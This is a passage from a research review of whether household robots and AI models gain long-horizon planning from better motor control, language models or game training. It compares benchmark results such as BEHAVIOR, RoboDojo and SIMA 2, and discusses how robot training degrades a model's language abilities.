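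The table compares these results with those of He and colleagues on the same ten chores. The two columns of results measure different things, and completing some of a chore's steps is much easier than completing the whole chore.

| Chore | Steps in reference plan | Steps completed by Rui and colleagues' system | Whole chores completed by He and colleagues' system, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a radio | 4 | 50% | 20 |
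| Make microwave popcorn | 8 | 46% | 29 |
| Move boxes to storage | 10 | 30% | 28 |
| Pick up trash | 12 | 22% | 30 |
| Set mousetraps | 12 | 8% | 25 |
| Hide Easter eggs | 12 | 0% | 5 |
| Bring in wood | 13 | 10% | 26 |
| Cook hot dogs | 13 | 10% | 26 |
| Put shoes on a rack | 14 | 12% | 20 |
| Freeze pies | 26 | 6% | 3 |

He and colleagues built a system that did much better, and it had no software agent to choose and check each skill. One likely reason is that its main network trained on complete demonstrations, which also show how people move from one skill to the next. But the model was also larger and of a different kind, and the system involved much more engineering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

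The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty. The system built by He and colleagues failed in a third of its attempts to turn on a radio, which takes four steps, but succeeded in all 30 attempts to pick up trash, which takes 12. Across those 30 attempts, the robot completed about 360 steps without making a mistake it couldn't correct.

It isn't obvious whether a bad hand-off is a failure of control or of planning. A robot that stops within reach of a can because it has to grasp it next is choosing an action for its effect on a later step, which is a very limited form of planning. But a policy can also learn to stop there because the demonstrators always did. In Rui and colleagues' stricter test, neither happened; the researchers foresaw the problem and made stopping within reach part of the check.

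### What the runner-up added

He and colleagues started with Cosmos 3, a world action model from Nvidia with 16 billion parameters, and trained it on demonstrations of all 100 chores. Several of their additions help the robot tell apart moments that look the same, such as a closed microwave before and after the bag goes in.

The two seconds of past images give the model a short memory and probably also help with control, because a single image doesn't show how fast things are moving. They don't go back far enough to show a bag that went into the microwave a minute ago. The team didn't measure the effect of the past images separately.

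The progress estimator chooses among 5 to 15 stages per chore, and the software usually moves to the next stage only when at least two of the last three estimates agree. The stage stays in place after the relevant images are gone, so it works as a longer memory. For example, it can indicate to the policy that the bag is probably already in the microwave.

Estimating the stage helped only a little. When He and colleagues replaced the estimate with a clock that moved through the stages at a steady pace, the Q-score fell from 0.494 to 0.480 and full-task success from 26.9% to 25.2%. This may be partly because they defined the stages by dividing each demonstration into equal lengths of time. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) had used the same method in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, but their team later found that on average only half the frames in a stage belonged to its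 most common step, and switched to stages based on the skills themselves.

A robot can identify which stage of a chore it has reached and still choose the wrong action. When packing books into a box, the newer policy from Larchenko and colleagues sometimes tried to pick up the books before positioning the box, even though it had identified the stage correctly.

Seventeen of the 100 chores start in the same kitchen, so their first images look alike. To separate such chores, He and colleagues divided the 100 into 17 groups, with no two chores in a group starting in the same room of the same house. For each group they trained an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights that changes how a network behaves. This raised the Q-score from 0.434 to 0.494 and full-task success from 21.3% to 26.9%. The adapters mainly help the robot avoid confusing one chore with another, which is different from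 planning. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, which also included successful robot attempts from another team.

Four more adapters, one each for picking up, placing, opening and closing, are meant to improve control. Each learned from examples across many chores, and the system chooses which one to use based on the progress estimator's prediction of the current skill. The full system scored 0.581 with these adapters, but the team published no matching test without them.

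The robot also did better when it looked at the scene more often. The model predicts about two seconds of movement at a time. The robot's Q-score was 0.575 when it carried out about 0.9 seconds of each prediction before making a new one, and 0.549 when it carried out about 1.7 seconds. The improvement is in control, since the robot can correct small errors sooner.

The world action model is the part of the system that most resembles planning. For each decision, it generates five possible sequences of movements, along with predicted images. The software then either averages the five sequences or selects the one most similar to the others. This makes the movement steadier, but the software doesn't compare the predicted outcomes to choose the best one. The predictions also end after about two seconds, long before most of the chore's later steps.

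None of these additions clearly involves long-horizon planning, yet the complete system more than doubled the 2025 winner's score on the same chores. A robot can apparently get much better at long tasks through better control and memory, a larger model and more training, even if its ability to plan stays the same.

### What a failed chore can show

Larchenko and colleagues reviewed failures by hand in ten chores, where full-task success rose from 20% in 2025 to 36% in 2026. About half of the 64 failures in 2026 came from poor dexterity, such as failing to pick up or place an object accurately. Only about a tenth came from doing steps in the wrong order, the category closest to a planning error.

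The number of dexterity failures hardly changed from 2025, even though the policy completed more chores. The team thinks this is because the robot now makes fewer early mistakes and so reaches more of the difficult steps. Counting failures can also understate planning problems, because a robot that drops the first object never reaches the step where it might put the fifth one in the wrong place.

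A small change in the scene can also make a robot fail a chore without making the chore harder to plan. The policy's Q-score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to 0 in 2026. In seven of the ten test cases, the bacon tray was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimetres below its position in the demonstrations, but the required sequence of steps was the same. The policy also failed in the other three cases, so the shelf can't be the only reason.

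He and colleagues give another reason not to blame every failure on a lack of planning. When they took the best result for each test case across all their past evaluations, the Q-score rose to 0.891 and full-task success to 79.5%. Choosing the best of many attempts raises any inconsistent system's score, and these attempts came from different versions of the system. Still, in about four-fifths of the test cases, some version had carried out a sequence of steps that worked, so the problem in those cases was doing it reliably.

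Completing a chore isn't good evidence of planning either, since people demonstrated each chore 200 times and the tests use the same chores with the objects and robot in different positions.

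## Can language models do the planning, and the control as well?

Household robots that learn from demonstrations copy their sequences of steps from people. A language model could supply these sequences instead, since it has learned from many written descriptions of how people do things. If the separate-source account is right, using a language model this way should make a robot better at long tasks even if its motor skill stays the same.

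### From choosing skills to moving the gripper

In 2022, Google researchers used a language model for planning in a robotics system called SayCan. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how the model split a request into small steps. To clean up a spill, for example, the robot would first get a rag and then go to the spill. The model's general knowledge helped it avoid poor choices, such as using a placemat as a rag. But it couldn't move the robot, so separate skills had to carry out each step, and for many tasks these skills were the bigger obstacle.

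A year later, Google's RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), used one network for both planning and control. It learned from 130,000 robot demonstrations to output positions and rotations for the gripper. The largest version had 55 billion parameters and could issue only one to three commands per second.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify gripper positions without further training on robot data. OpenAI presented it as a general model that is especially good at using a computer, but its launch videos included 3D models of a house and a car transmission, which made people wonder whether its spatial reasoning would also work on robots. Within weeks, users had it controlling a cheap robot arm to slice cucumbers and paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

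### Practising a chore in writing

Larchenko and colleagues used Astra on the 14 BEHAVIOR chores where it met an average of 0.639 of the goal conditions, compared with 0.108 for their learned policy. They did not train its weights. Instead, Astra practised each chore beforehand in simulated scenes that were not part of the test:

1. It read the instruction, the goal conditions, the human demonstrations and its notes from other chores, then listed the hard parts, such as grasps and doors.
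2. It practised one part at a time. It saved the scene just before that part, made an attempt, checked which goal conditions held, and could then restore the scene.
3. If a part kept failing, it stepped through two or three demonstrations of that part and compared the person's movements with its own.
4. Once a part worked, it wrote a short recipe with the exact commands and measurements.
5. It then attempted the whole chore from the beginning and wrote a procedure for later use.

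Each test began with a copy of this practice conversation and the notes. Astra could no longer restore the scene or check the goal conditions.

Astra controlled the robot with three tools. One returned camera images and joint positions, and another used depth measurements to calculate where every pixel was in space. The third sent a goal, such as a gripper position, to a conventional controller, which calculated the joint movements 30 times per second until the robot reached the goal or got stuck. Astra had no touch data, so it had to judge from the images and finger positions whether a grasp was holding.

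The team rebuilt these tools several times and thinks this mattered more than the wording of the prompts. An early version estimated positions from the images alone and missed grasps by centimetres. Another sent short sequences of movements, and Astra couldn't tell afterwards what had happened. The learned policy had no depth measurements and no controller of this kind, so some of Astra's advantage probably came from better measurement and control rather than better plans.

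Astra also learned a lot about movement from practice. A recipe with exact commands for a grasp is a form of motor skill, although it is stored as text instead of in a network's weights. Astra had already seen a working order of steps in the demonstrations, so its score doesn't measure how well it would plan an unfamiliar chore.

But Astra did more than replay its notes. In the last two days of practice, the team moved it to training scenes with layouts it had not seen, and it succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts.

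### How lopsided was the comparison?

Astra practised 27 chores, and the team gave it the 14 on which the policy was weak and one of two other conditions held. Either Astra had done better in trials, or the policy scored so close to zero that using Astra risked little. This selection favours Astra but can't account for its whole score, because Astra would have averaged 0.33 over all 27 chores even if it had scored zero on the other 13. That average would be lower than the policy's 0.392 over all 100 chores, so the result does not show that Astra is better at household chores in general.

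The simulation also paused while Astra computed its next move, whereas in a real kitchen the bacon would keep frying. The median episode took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the simulated events would have taken in real time, and cost tens of dollars.

The team had first tried using Astra only for short interventions. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, monitored the camera feeds while the learned policy controlled the robot. If the policy stopped making progress, Astra could take over for up to 900 control steps (30 seconds), at most three times per episode. The team found no gain it could attribute to these interventions. On one chore, two runs scored 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the policy alone, but in one of those runs Astra never took over.

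On two chores that involved attaching parts, the combined system scored zero in all eight tests. Astra's interventions helped the robot recover temporarily, but each time control then returned to a policy that couldn't do the precise final step.

### When does a plan help a trained policy?

RoboDojo, a benchmark of mostly difficult tasks for two-armed robots, provides a cleaner comparison. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra and a version of π0.5 trained on RoboDojo, separately and together.

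| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% |
| Astra controls the arms | 15.6% |
| π0.5 proposes movements, Astra reviews them four at a time | 25.8% |
| Astra controls the arms after studying demonstrations | 29.7% |
| π0.5 proposes and Astra reviews, after studying demonstrations | 54.2% |

The second arrangement, which resembles SayCan, is the most direct test of the separate-source account, and it didn't improve success. Either Astra's subgoals were no better than what the policy would have done anyway, or the policy hadn't learned to follow them or was too clumsy to achieve them. The large improvement came when Astra could accept, change or reject each movement before the robot made it.

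Like hand-offs between skills, this kind of review is hard to classify as planning or control, because Astra may correct a grasp to suit what the robot has to do with the object next.

The robotics company Galbot found a similar benefit on ten RoboDojo tasks in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Astra succeeded in 26% of attempts by itself and 48% when it reviewed movements proposed by the policy π0.5. In the combined runs, π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the control steps. Adding it helped most when the robot had to build a tower, fold clothes or copy a sorting sequence.

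The result was different on ten tasks from RoboLab, which mostly involve picking things up and putting them down with one arm. Astra succeeded in 98% of attempts by itself and 92% with π0.5's help, while π0.5 alone managed 36%. This version of π0.5 had not trained on RoboLab tasks, so Astra may have wasted effort correcting bad suggestions. Trained motor skill seems most useful when the movements are difficult and the training matches the task.

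These results also suggest why Astra's short interventions failed on BEHAVIOR. On RoboDojo, Astra reviewed the policy's movements throughout the task and could prevent mistakes, whereas on BEHAVIOR it could intervene only after the policy got stuck. But the tasks also differed, so timing may not fully explain the failure.

### Hands, legs and a humanoid

Astra's control gets much worse when the robot has fingers. Galbot used ten simulated tasks with human-like hands and scored performance out of 100, with partial credit. Astra scored 16.6 alone, π0.5 scored 44.2, and the two together scored 61.6. In the combined system, Astra changed only 12% of the control steps. Alone, it often failed to get a firm grasp, for example because closing all the fingers at once pushed the object away.

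Walking was harder still when Astra had to generate detailed movements for the whole body. It failed all five attempts at an obstacle course, although the robot became more stable and got further. A run of 30 simulated seconds required 250 calls to the model, which averaged 40 seconds each and took nearly three hours in total.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested newer models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes. Across ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

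GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Yet across 90 episodes with all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The number of steps can't be the main difficulty, because loading the dishwasher meant moving a single dish, while playing a melody takes more actions, though each is just a key press.

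Simple motor skill therefore still limits what these models can do, since a model that can find checkmate can't necessarily pick up a plate.

### Astra's own trouble with long tasks

Astra also struggles with long tasks for reasons other than clumsiness. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports results on 12 benchmarks, and Astra could study demonstrations before most of them. Without extra steps, its success rates were lowest on BEHAVIOR and a long navigation test. Allowing ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo, to 81.9%, because it could notice mistakes and try again. The same increase helped only a little on the navigation test.

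Astra sometimes undid its own work. In one task, it put away a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on a stand, then pulled the headphones off when it went back to adjust an earcup. In another test, it left a refrigerator open while focusing on the current step. Avoiding such failures requires keeping track of the results of earlier steps as well as choosing what to do next, and better grasping wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

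The same researchers also ran Astra on eight real robots without demonstrations, although people supplied written information about the robots and sometimes the tasks. It succeeded in 17 of 18 trials that required picking up and placing rigid objects, but in only 9 of 23 that required navigating and searching, and in none of the 11 that required inserting a plug.

One real-robot trial provides better evidence of planning than any of the BEHAVIOR scores. Astra had to put a flower in a vase, but the arm holding the flower blocked its own camera's view of the opening. Astra moved the other arm so that its camera pointed at the vase, then inserted the flower. Moving the second arm was useful only because it made a later step possible. The researchers note that human operators rarely move an arm to get a better view, because they can see the scene directly, so robots that copy them have few chances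 to learn it. Still, this is one short task, and it shows foresight over a step or two rather than a whole chore.

### The rankings, and what researchers make of them

Astra briefly had the top rating on RoboDojo, ahead of π0.5 and other models built for robots. The researchers Williams interviewed disagree about what this means. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, thinks it is "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and action. Zeyu Shen of Princeton expects specialised models to remain necessary, because Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on a robot, so the robot would probably need a smaller onboard model in case its internet connection failed.

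Both may be right, but about different jobs. A robot sorting objects on a table can wait a few seconds between movements, while one that has started to fall over can't. The combined systems already divide the work this way, with a fast controller or policy moving the robot and a slow language model monitoring it.

By November, language models held the top two places in an index that combines many robot benchmarks, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The best system's relative capability rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. Over the same three months, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% on the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest.

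This jump came when general language models replaced models trained on robot data at the top of the index. It looks like the jump that the discontinuous account predicts, but the index doesn't show any one agent suddenly learning to plan as its motor skill improved. Language models may have gradually become better at controlling robots over many versions, and attracted little attention until they overtook the specialized models.

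### The same movements with better explanations

A language model can also help when a trained policy controls all the movement. In *ARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) added written explanations to about 75,000 existing robot demonstrations, then retrained robot models on them without collecting new movement data.

To produce the explanations, one AI model described each recording and picked out important moments. Another then wrote a short paragraph about each moment, covering what was true at that point, why it mattered, what the next action should achieve, what the robot should avoid, and whether the task was finished. For example, when a robot has to put a marker in a pot, the explanation might be that the marker is still outside the pot, so the gripper should approach carefully and grasp it without knocking it over.

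During training, the policy received the explanation along with the images and the instruction. For π0.5, about 5% of the explanations contradicted what the robot did in the recording, and training penalised the policy if it predicted nearly the same movement anyway. This made it harder for the policy to ignore the text. When the robot is running, a separate vision-language model writes new explanations from the current camera images while the policy continues to move the robot.

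The table shows success rates on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, for instructions at different levels of detail. Cosmos3-Nano is a world action model from Nvidia.

| Instructions | π0.5 | π0.5 with ARC | Cosmos3-Nano | Cosmos3-Nano with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 15.2% | 45.1% | 20.6% | 44.9% |
| Default | 28.0% | 45.3% | 36.8% | 48.8% |
| Specific | 28.1% | 45.0% | 39.7% | 51.2% |

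Part of the benefit comes from working out what a vague instruction means. But π0.5 still gained 17 percentage points when the instruction was already specific, so the explanations must help in other ways too.

The extra training alone is unlikely to explain the gain. When the researchers trained Cosmos3-Nano further on the same data without explanations, it needed about 4.3 times as many updates to reach the same success rate. The improvement was larger on real robots than in simulation. *ARC* raised π0.5's success rate from 9.5% to 91.7% on real-robot tasks that tested reasoning, including some with several steps.

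These gains suggest that the recordings already contained many of the movements the robot needed, and that the original policy often failed to use them at the right time. A robot that fails on longer tasks may therefore not need more practice at moving. Similarly, Men and colleagues' crafting model did much better when its training text described the effect of each action.

Most of the planning knowledge probably came from the language models that wrote the explanations. However, each explanation covers only the next action and its immediate effect, so a policy could benefit from them without planning far ahead. Some of the tests, such as putting everything made of wood into a bowl, also depend more on understanding than on foresight.

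The form of the text also matters. When the researchers trained π0.5 with simpler labels, such as the current subtask, the part of the network that produces movements gave the text little weight. They suspect the text was redundant because the network could predict the label from the image. The RoboDojo policy may have made little use of Astra's subgoals for the same reason. If so, that failed test is weak evidence about the quality of Astra's plans.

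### A second route to planning

Astra is strong evidence that planning doesn't have to develop from a robot's motor skill. It can also plan in settings without a body. ARC-AGI-3, which is unrelated to the robot training method, is a set of abstract games in which an agent has to discover the rules, work out the goal and find a way to reach it. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% when it could reuse its earlier reasoning, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes.

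The incremental account could still be true of robots that learn mainly by moving. To test that, researchers would have to increase an agent's control training, hold everything else fixed and measure its planning. None of the experiments with Astra did this.

Some results also count against the strictest version of the separate-source account, which holds that engineers can develop planning and motor skill separately and then join them together. Astra's subgoals did not help a weak policy on RoboDojo, and the combined systems worked best when the language model could see the result of each movement and respond to it. Astra also needed practice, demonstrations or a trained policy to do well on many of the harder tasks.

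It is also unclear how much of Astra's planning comes from text. The model can carry out computer tasks that take about 40 minutes, and its training probably included a lot of practice at such tasks. A wrong click can have consequences many steps later, much as a wrong push can in Sokoban. Astra may have learned to plan partly by acting, although without a body. If so, its planning would still come from something other than motor skill, but not from language alone.

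For someone building a household robot today, adding a language model is probably a faster way to get planning than waiting for planning to emerge from better control. The robot would still need to handle objects well and respond in real time as its surroundings change.

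## Does learning to act improve abstract reasoning?

Language models can write plans for robots, but it is less clear whether learning control tasks makes a model better at mathematics or logic. Researchers can test this by giving a model that already reads and reasons the same written problems before and after training it to act. A higher score afterward suggests that the training improved the model's reasoning, while an unchanged score shows only that the training preserved it.

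### From Snake to geometry

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) report higher scores after using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on two simple games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board. The model receives a picture of the board and a list of coordinates, writes out its reasoning, and names the best next move and the moves that would kill its snake. In Rotation, it sees two pictures of an object and decides whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

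The table compares the original model with one trained on both games and one that another team had trained on mathematics problems.

| Test (average accuracy) | Original model | Trained on games | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7% | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Arithmetic and counting with pictures of objects | 54.9% | 81.7% | 79.3% |
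| College-level questions in many subjects | 45.7% | 47.7% | 46.4% |

The game-trained model's large lead over the mathematics-trained model in geometry is misleading. It comes entirely from one of the two geometry tests, on which the mathematics-trained model scored 3.8%, down from the original model's 45.6%. The drop probably reflects a problem with the format of the answers. On the other test, the mathematics-trained model did slightly better than the game-trained one.

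The improvement over the original model is harder to dismiss. Xie and colleagues repeated the Snake training, changing one feature at a time, and averaged the results across the mathematics, geometry and object-picture tests.

| Training on Snake | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.1% |
| Full method | 62.3% |
| Random moves marked as correct | 49.4% |
| Coordinates in text, without pictures | 59.6% |
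| Without hints on how to reason | 59.5% |
| Imitation of the correct answers | 47.2% |

The gain almost disappeared when random moves were marked as correct, so extra training alone can't explain it, and the model had to learn something about the game. But about 70% of the average gain came from the pictures of objects, where training on mathematics helped almost as much. Training on Snake raised the mathematics average by only 1.7 percentage points.

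### Motor skill or geometry in words?

The games involve very little motor skill. The model writes a move such as "UP" and can take as long as it needs to decide, and Rotation has no moves at all. Even in Snake, a separate network played the games that supplied the training positions, and the model was rewarded for judging one position at a time, so it never encountered the later consequences of a move.

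The model practised spatial reasoning in words. The Snake prompt lists the positions of the apples and both snakes, and includes a hint to find the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. Training on these coordinates without pictures produced about four-fifths of the gain. The kinds of question that improved also fit this explanation. Training on Snake helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, and training on Rotation helped most with questions about angles and lengths.

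Xie and colleagues say that the model saw no equations or worked solutions during this training, but some of the Rotation prompts mention rotation matrices and include short worked examples, one of which has the direction of rotation wrong. Removing these hints lowered the average for Rotation only from 62.6% to 61.4%, so they can't account for most of the gain.

The model's results on unfamiliar Atari games also suggest that it didn't gain much motor skill. Its total score over seven games rose from 1,253 to 2,251, with most of the increase in Ms. Pacman, a maze game. In Pong and Breakout, which depend on hitting a moving ball, it did no better than before.

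The training may also have made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Xie and colleagues let the models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The original model could already solve many of these problems, but not consistently, and it overtook the game-trained model as the number of attempts grew.

### Playing whole games

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether learning to act improves reasoning. They rebuilt well-known games as grids of text symbols and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100 of them. The model played whole games of up to 512 moves, so an early move could affect the model's reward much later.

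After this training, the model solved 63.48% of problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks, which was more than the original model or versions trained on mathematics or code. Learning to choose actions can therefore improve reasoning outside the game. But the model, like the Sokoban agents, only had to name each move, and software carried it out perfectly, so this is evidence about practice at making decisions rather than about motor skill.

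*Stratagem* (2026) warns that what a model learns from a game may not transfer to other tasks if the model is rewarded only for winning. Its training method adds a reward for reasoning that could apply elsewhere, and the paper reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. Some of that improvement presumably comes from the extra reward rather than from playing the game.

### What robot training does to a language model

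When the actions are motor commands, most results show abstract reasoning getting worse. Three studies compared vision-language models with robot models built from them. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, which is based on Prismatic. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL on robot data. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 and its relative π0-FAST, both built from Google's PaliGemma.

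| Robot model | Test | Before robot training | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | College-level questions | 35.0 | 26.3 | Hancock and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | Questions about text in pictures | 42.5 | 0 | Hancock and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL with robot training | Whether an object is in a picture | 88.87 | 0.04 | Yu and colleagues |
| π0-FAST | General questions about pictures | 53.8 | 9.9 | Aissi and colleagues |
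| π0.5 | General questions about pictures | 53.8 | 8.2 | Aissi and colleagues |
| π0.5 | Spatial questions about robot scenes | 21.7 | 0 | Aissi and colleagues |

The last row is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that control teaches spatial understanding, because its questions are about the kind of scene the robot works in.

However, some of these scores are too low to measure reasoning. The test in the third row consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score of 0.04% means the model had almost stopped answering yes or no. *LangForce* (2026) describes a similar robot model that couldn't hold a coherent conversation even when given only text. A model in this state might still have some of the necessary knowledge but be unable to put it into words. OpenVLA's 26.3% on college-level questions, most of them multiple-choice, is also close to what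 guessing would give. A related model that writes out its reasoning before it acts did no better.

### Why the damage happens

One cause is that training only on robot demonstrations doesn't penalize a model for forgetting how to answer questions. Many VLAs make the forgetting worse by representing movements with the tokens that the language model is least likely to use, so training has to change the network a great deal. Hancock and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3, before any robot training, assigned far higher probability to movements described in ordinary words than to the same movements in such tokens.

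Training the part of the network that produces smooth movements can also disrupt what the pretrained model has learned. Developers often attach this part as a new module with random weights. During training, gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce the error, pass from the module back into the pretrained model. The disruption comes from the early gradients, because the module's weights are still random.

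*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports these effects in π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. When told to put a spoon in a bin, a robot running π0 picked up a piece of trash instead. On a table-clearing task, π0 also needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the paper's improved method to reach similar performance.

### Protecting what the model knows

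Their remedy, knowledge insulation, lets the movement module read the pretrained network's activity but stops the module's gradients from changing that network. To learn about robots, the pretrained network trains separately to predict movements as tokens, and it also trains on ordinary questions and captions from the web. When the robot runs, the module produces the movements, which is faster than generating them as tokens.

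Freezing the pretrained network would protect it completely, but a robot trained that way scored 0% at folding shirts. The network had learned from web images and text, which evidently didn't contain enough of what a robot needs. Yu and colleagues instead run a frozen copy beside a trainable one that can draw on it. On four simulated tasks, this raised one model's average success from 52.5% to 58.4%.

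Adding web data to the training is a common alternative, but it doesn't always work. Yu and colleagues mixed general questions with robot data in equal amounts, and the model's scores still fell steeply. π0.5 also trained on web data, yet it did very badly in the tests by Aissi and colleagues. Web data did, however, help the robot follow instructions about objects it had never seen in the knowledge insulation experiments.

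Hancock and colleagues instead wrote the movements as text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". They trained Gemma 3 on these descriptions by adding a small set of adjustable weights without changing the original ones. The model's score on college-level questions fell only from 46.0 to 42.7.

The small set of weights seems to explain most of the protection, because a version that used arbitrary tokens for the digits still scored 45.9. Writing the movements with ordinary digits mattered more for the robot's behaviour. When Hancock and colleagues asked the robot to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a character from Pokémon, it succeeded 60% of the time with ordinary digits and 30% with arbitrary tokens. However, the model typically took 6.1 seconds to generate each set of movements, and it couldn't rotate the gripper.

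Aissi and colleagues repair the damage afterwards. For each layer, they subtract the original weights from the robot model's weights and split the difference into separate components:

merged weights = original weights + Σ αₖ × componentₖ.

Each αₖ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting them all to 0 gives the original language model, and setting them all to 1 gives the robot model. The method learns which components to keep by testing both language and movement. Averaging the two models' weights gave a robot that failed every task. With a separate α for each component, the merged π0.5 succeeded on about 90% of simulated robot tasks and scored 48.7 on general questions about pictures, up from 8.2.

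### Preserving reasoning is not adding it

The merged model recovered well, to a score of 48.7, but the original PaliGemma scored 53.8. The merged model also scored lower than the original on all seven language and visual-question measures that Aissi and colleagues used. Robot training therefore brought no visible improvement in the model's understanding, even after they had repaired most of the damage.

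Gemma 3 trained on movements expressed as text is a partial exception, improving on three of the 12 tests and declining on the other nine. But its training data also included descriptions of subtasks and movements that Google's Gemini, a more capable model, had written. Hancock and colleagues didn't separate the effect of this text from the effect of the movements, so the three improvements may have nothing to do with learning to control a robot.

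The knowledge insulation study measured how well robots followed instructions and completed tasks, so it doesn't show whether learning to act improves abstract reasoning. A robot that picks up the right spoon has kept some of its understanding of language, but it hasn't necessarily become better at logic.

### What PaLM-E transferred

The hope that robot data would improve a general model comes partly from PaLM-E, a Google model with up to 562 billion parameters. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reported "positive transfer", measured on robot tasks, from training on many kinds of data together. In one experiment, the model had only 320 examples of each of two kinds of planning problem, such as working out which blocks to move before stacking two others. When trained on that robot's data alone, it succeeded 30.6% of the time on one kind and 32.9% on the other. Adding data from other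 robots and a large amount of web data raised both rates to about 74%.

Only 8.9% of PaLM-E's full training mixture came from robots, so the web data may account for much of the benefit. PaLM-E also didn't learn motor control, since it wrote plans in words and separate policies moved the robot.

The PaLM-E paper also uses 21 standard tests to check whether this training changed the model's general language ability. The table shows each version's change relative to the language model it started from.

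| Size of PaLM-E | Understanding language | Generating language |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | −15.0% | −87.3% |
| 84 billion | −4.3% | −61.6% |
| 562 billion | +0.4% | −3.8% |

Larger models forgot much less, which is encouraging for anyone who wants one model to do both jobs. The only gain was 0.4%, which is too small to show that the model reasoned better. Most of the training data was images and text from the web, so we can't infer much about the effect of robot data in particular from either the losses or the gain.

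Training on movements doesn't reliably help even with other robot tasks. *VLAFlow* (2026), which used about 5,000 hours of data from many kinds of robot, found that training on actions alone could make a model worse at later tasks that differed greatly from the training data. Transfer was more stable when the model also learned from written descriptions of the actions and learned to predict what the robot would see next. *LAP* (2026) also trains models to predict actions in words, and reports good transfer from one robot arm to another, but not to problems without a robot.

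### Mathematics after learning to play with a keyboard and mouse

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) provides the most direct test because it measured a model's performance in mathematics, science and programming before and after the model learned to act. The researchers trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Gemini, to play 3D video games by viewing the screen and issuing keyboard-and-mouse commands. This requires far more low-level control than naming a move in Snake, although the agent has no physical body. The model completed 3.2% of the game tasks before training, and its success rate afterward was close to that of experienced human players.

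The table shows how its scores changed relative to the original model. A fall of 25% would take a model from 80 correct answers to 60.

| Test | After imitation learning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |

*SIMA 2* calls these losses minor, and they are compared with OpenVLA's zeros, but losing a quarter of the mathematics score is a substantial decline. After reinforcement learning, the mathematics score partly recovered while the science and programming scores fell further, so reinforcement learning didn't produce the general improvement seen after training on text games.

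The training method may explain part of the difference between the game studies and the robot studies. Most robot models learn by imitation, and when Xie and colleagues used imitation instead of reinforcement learning on Snake, the model's average mathematics score fell from 47.7% to 38.0%. The model trained by reinforcement learning also wrote out its reasoning before every answer, so it kept practising the skill that the mathematics tests require, while most robot models practise only movements.

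Learning to control a body may therefore teach a model something useful for reasoning, and forgetting may hide the benefit. If so, the benefit in *SIMA 2* was too small to outweigh the losses, even though the agent had become good at controlling its character.

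## Which experiments could separate the rival accounts?

A robot's success rate on a chore depends on how well it sees, moves, remembers and plans. If its success rate at making popcorn doubles, it may have gained a firmer grip, kept better track of whether the bag is in the microwave, or learned to open the door before filling both hands. Supporters of all three accounts could therefore claim the improvement as evidence.

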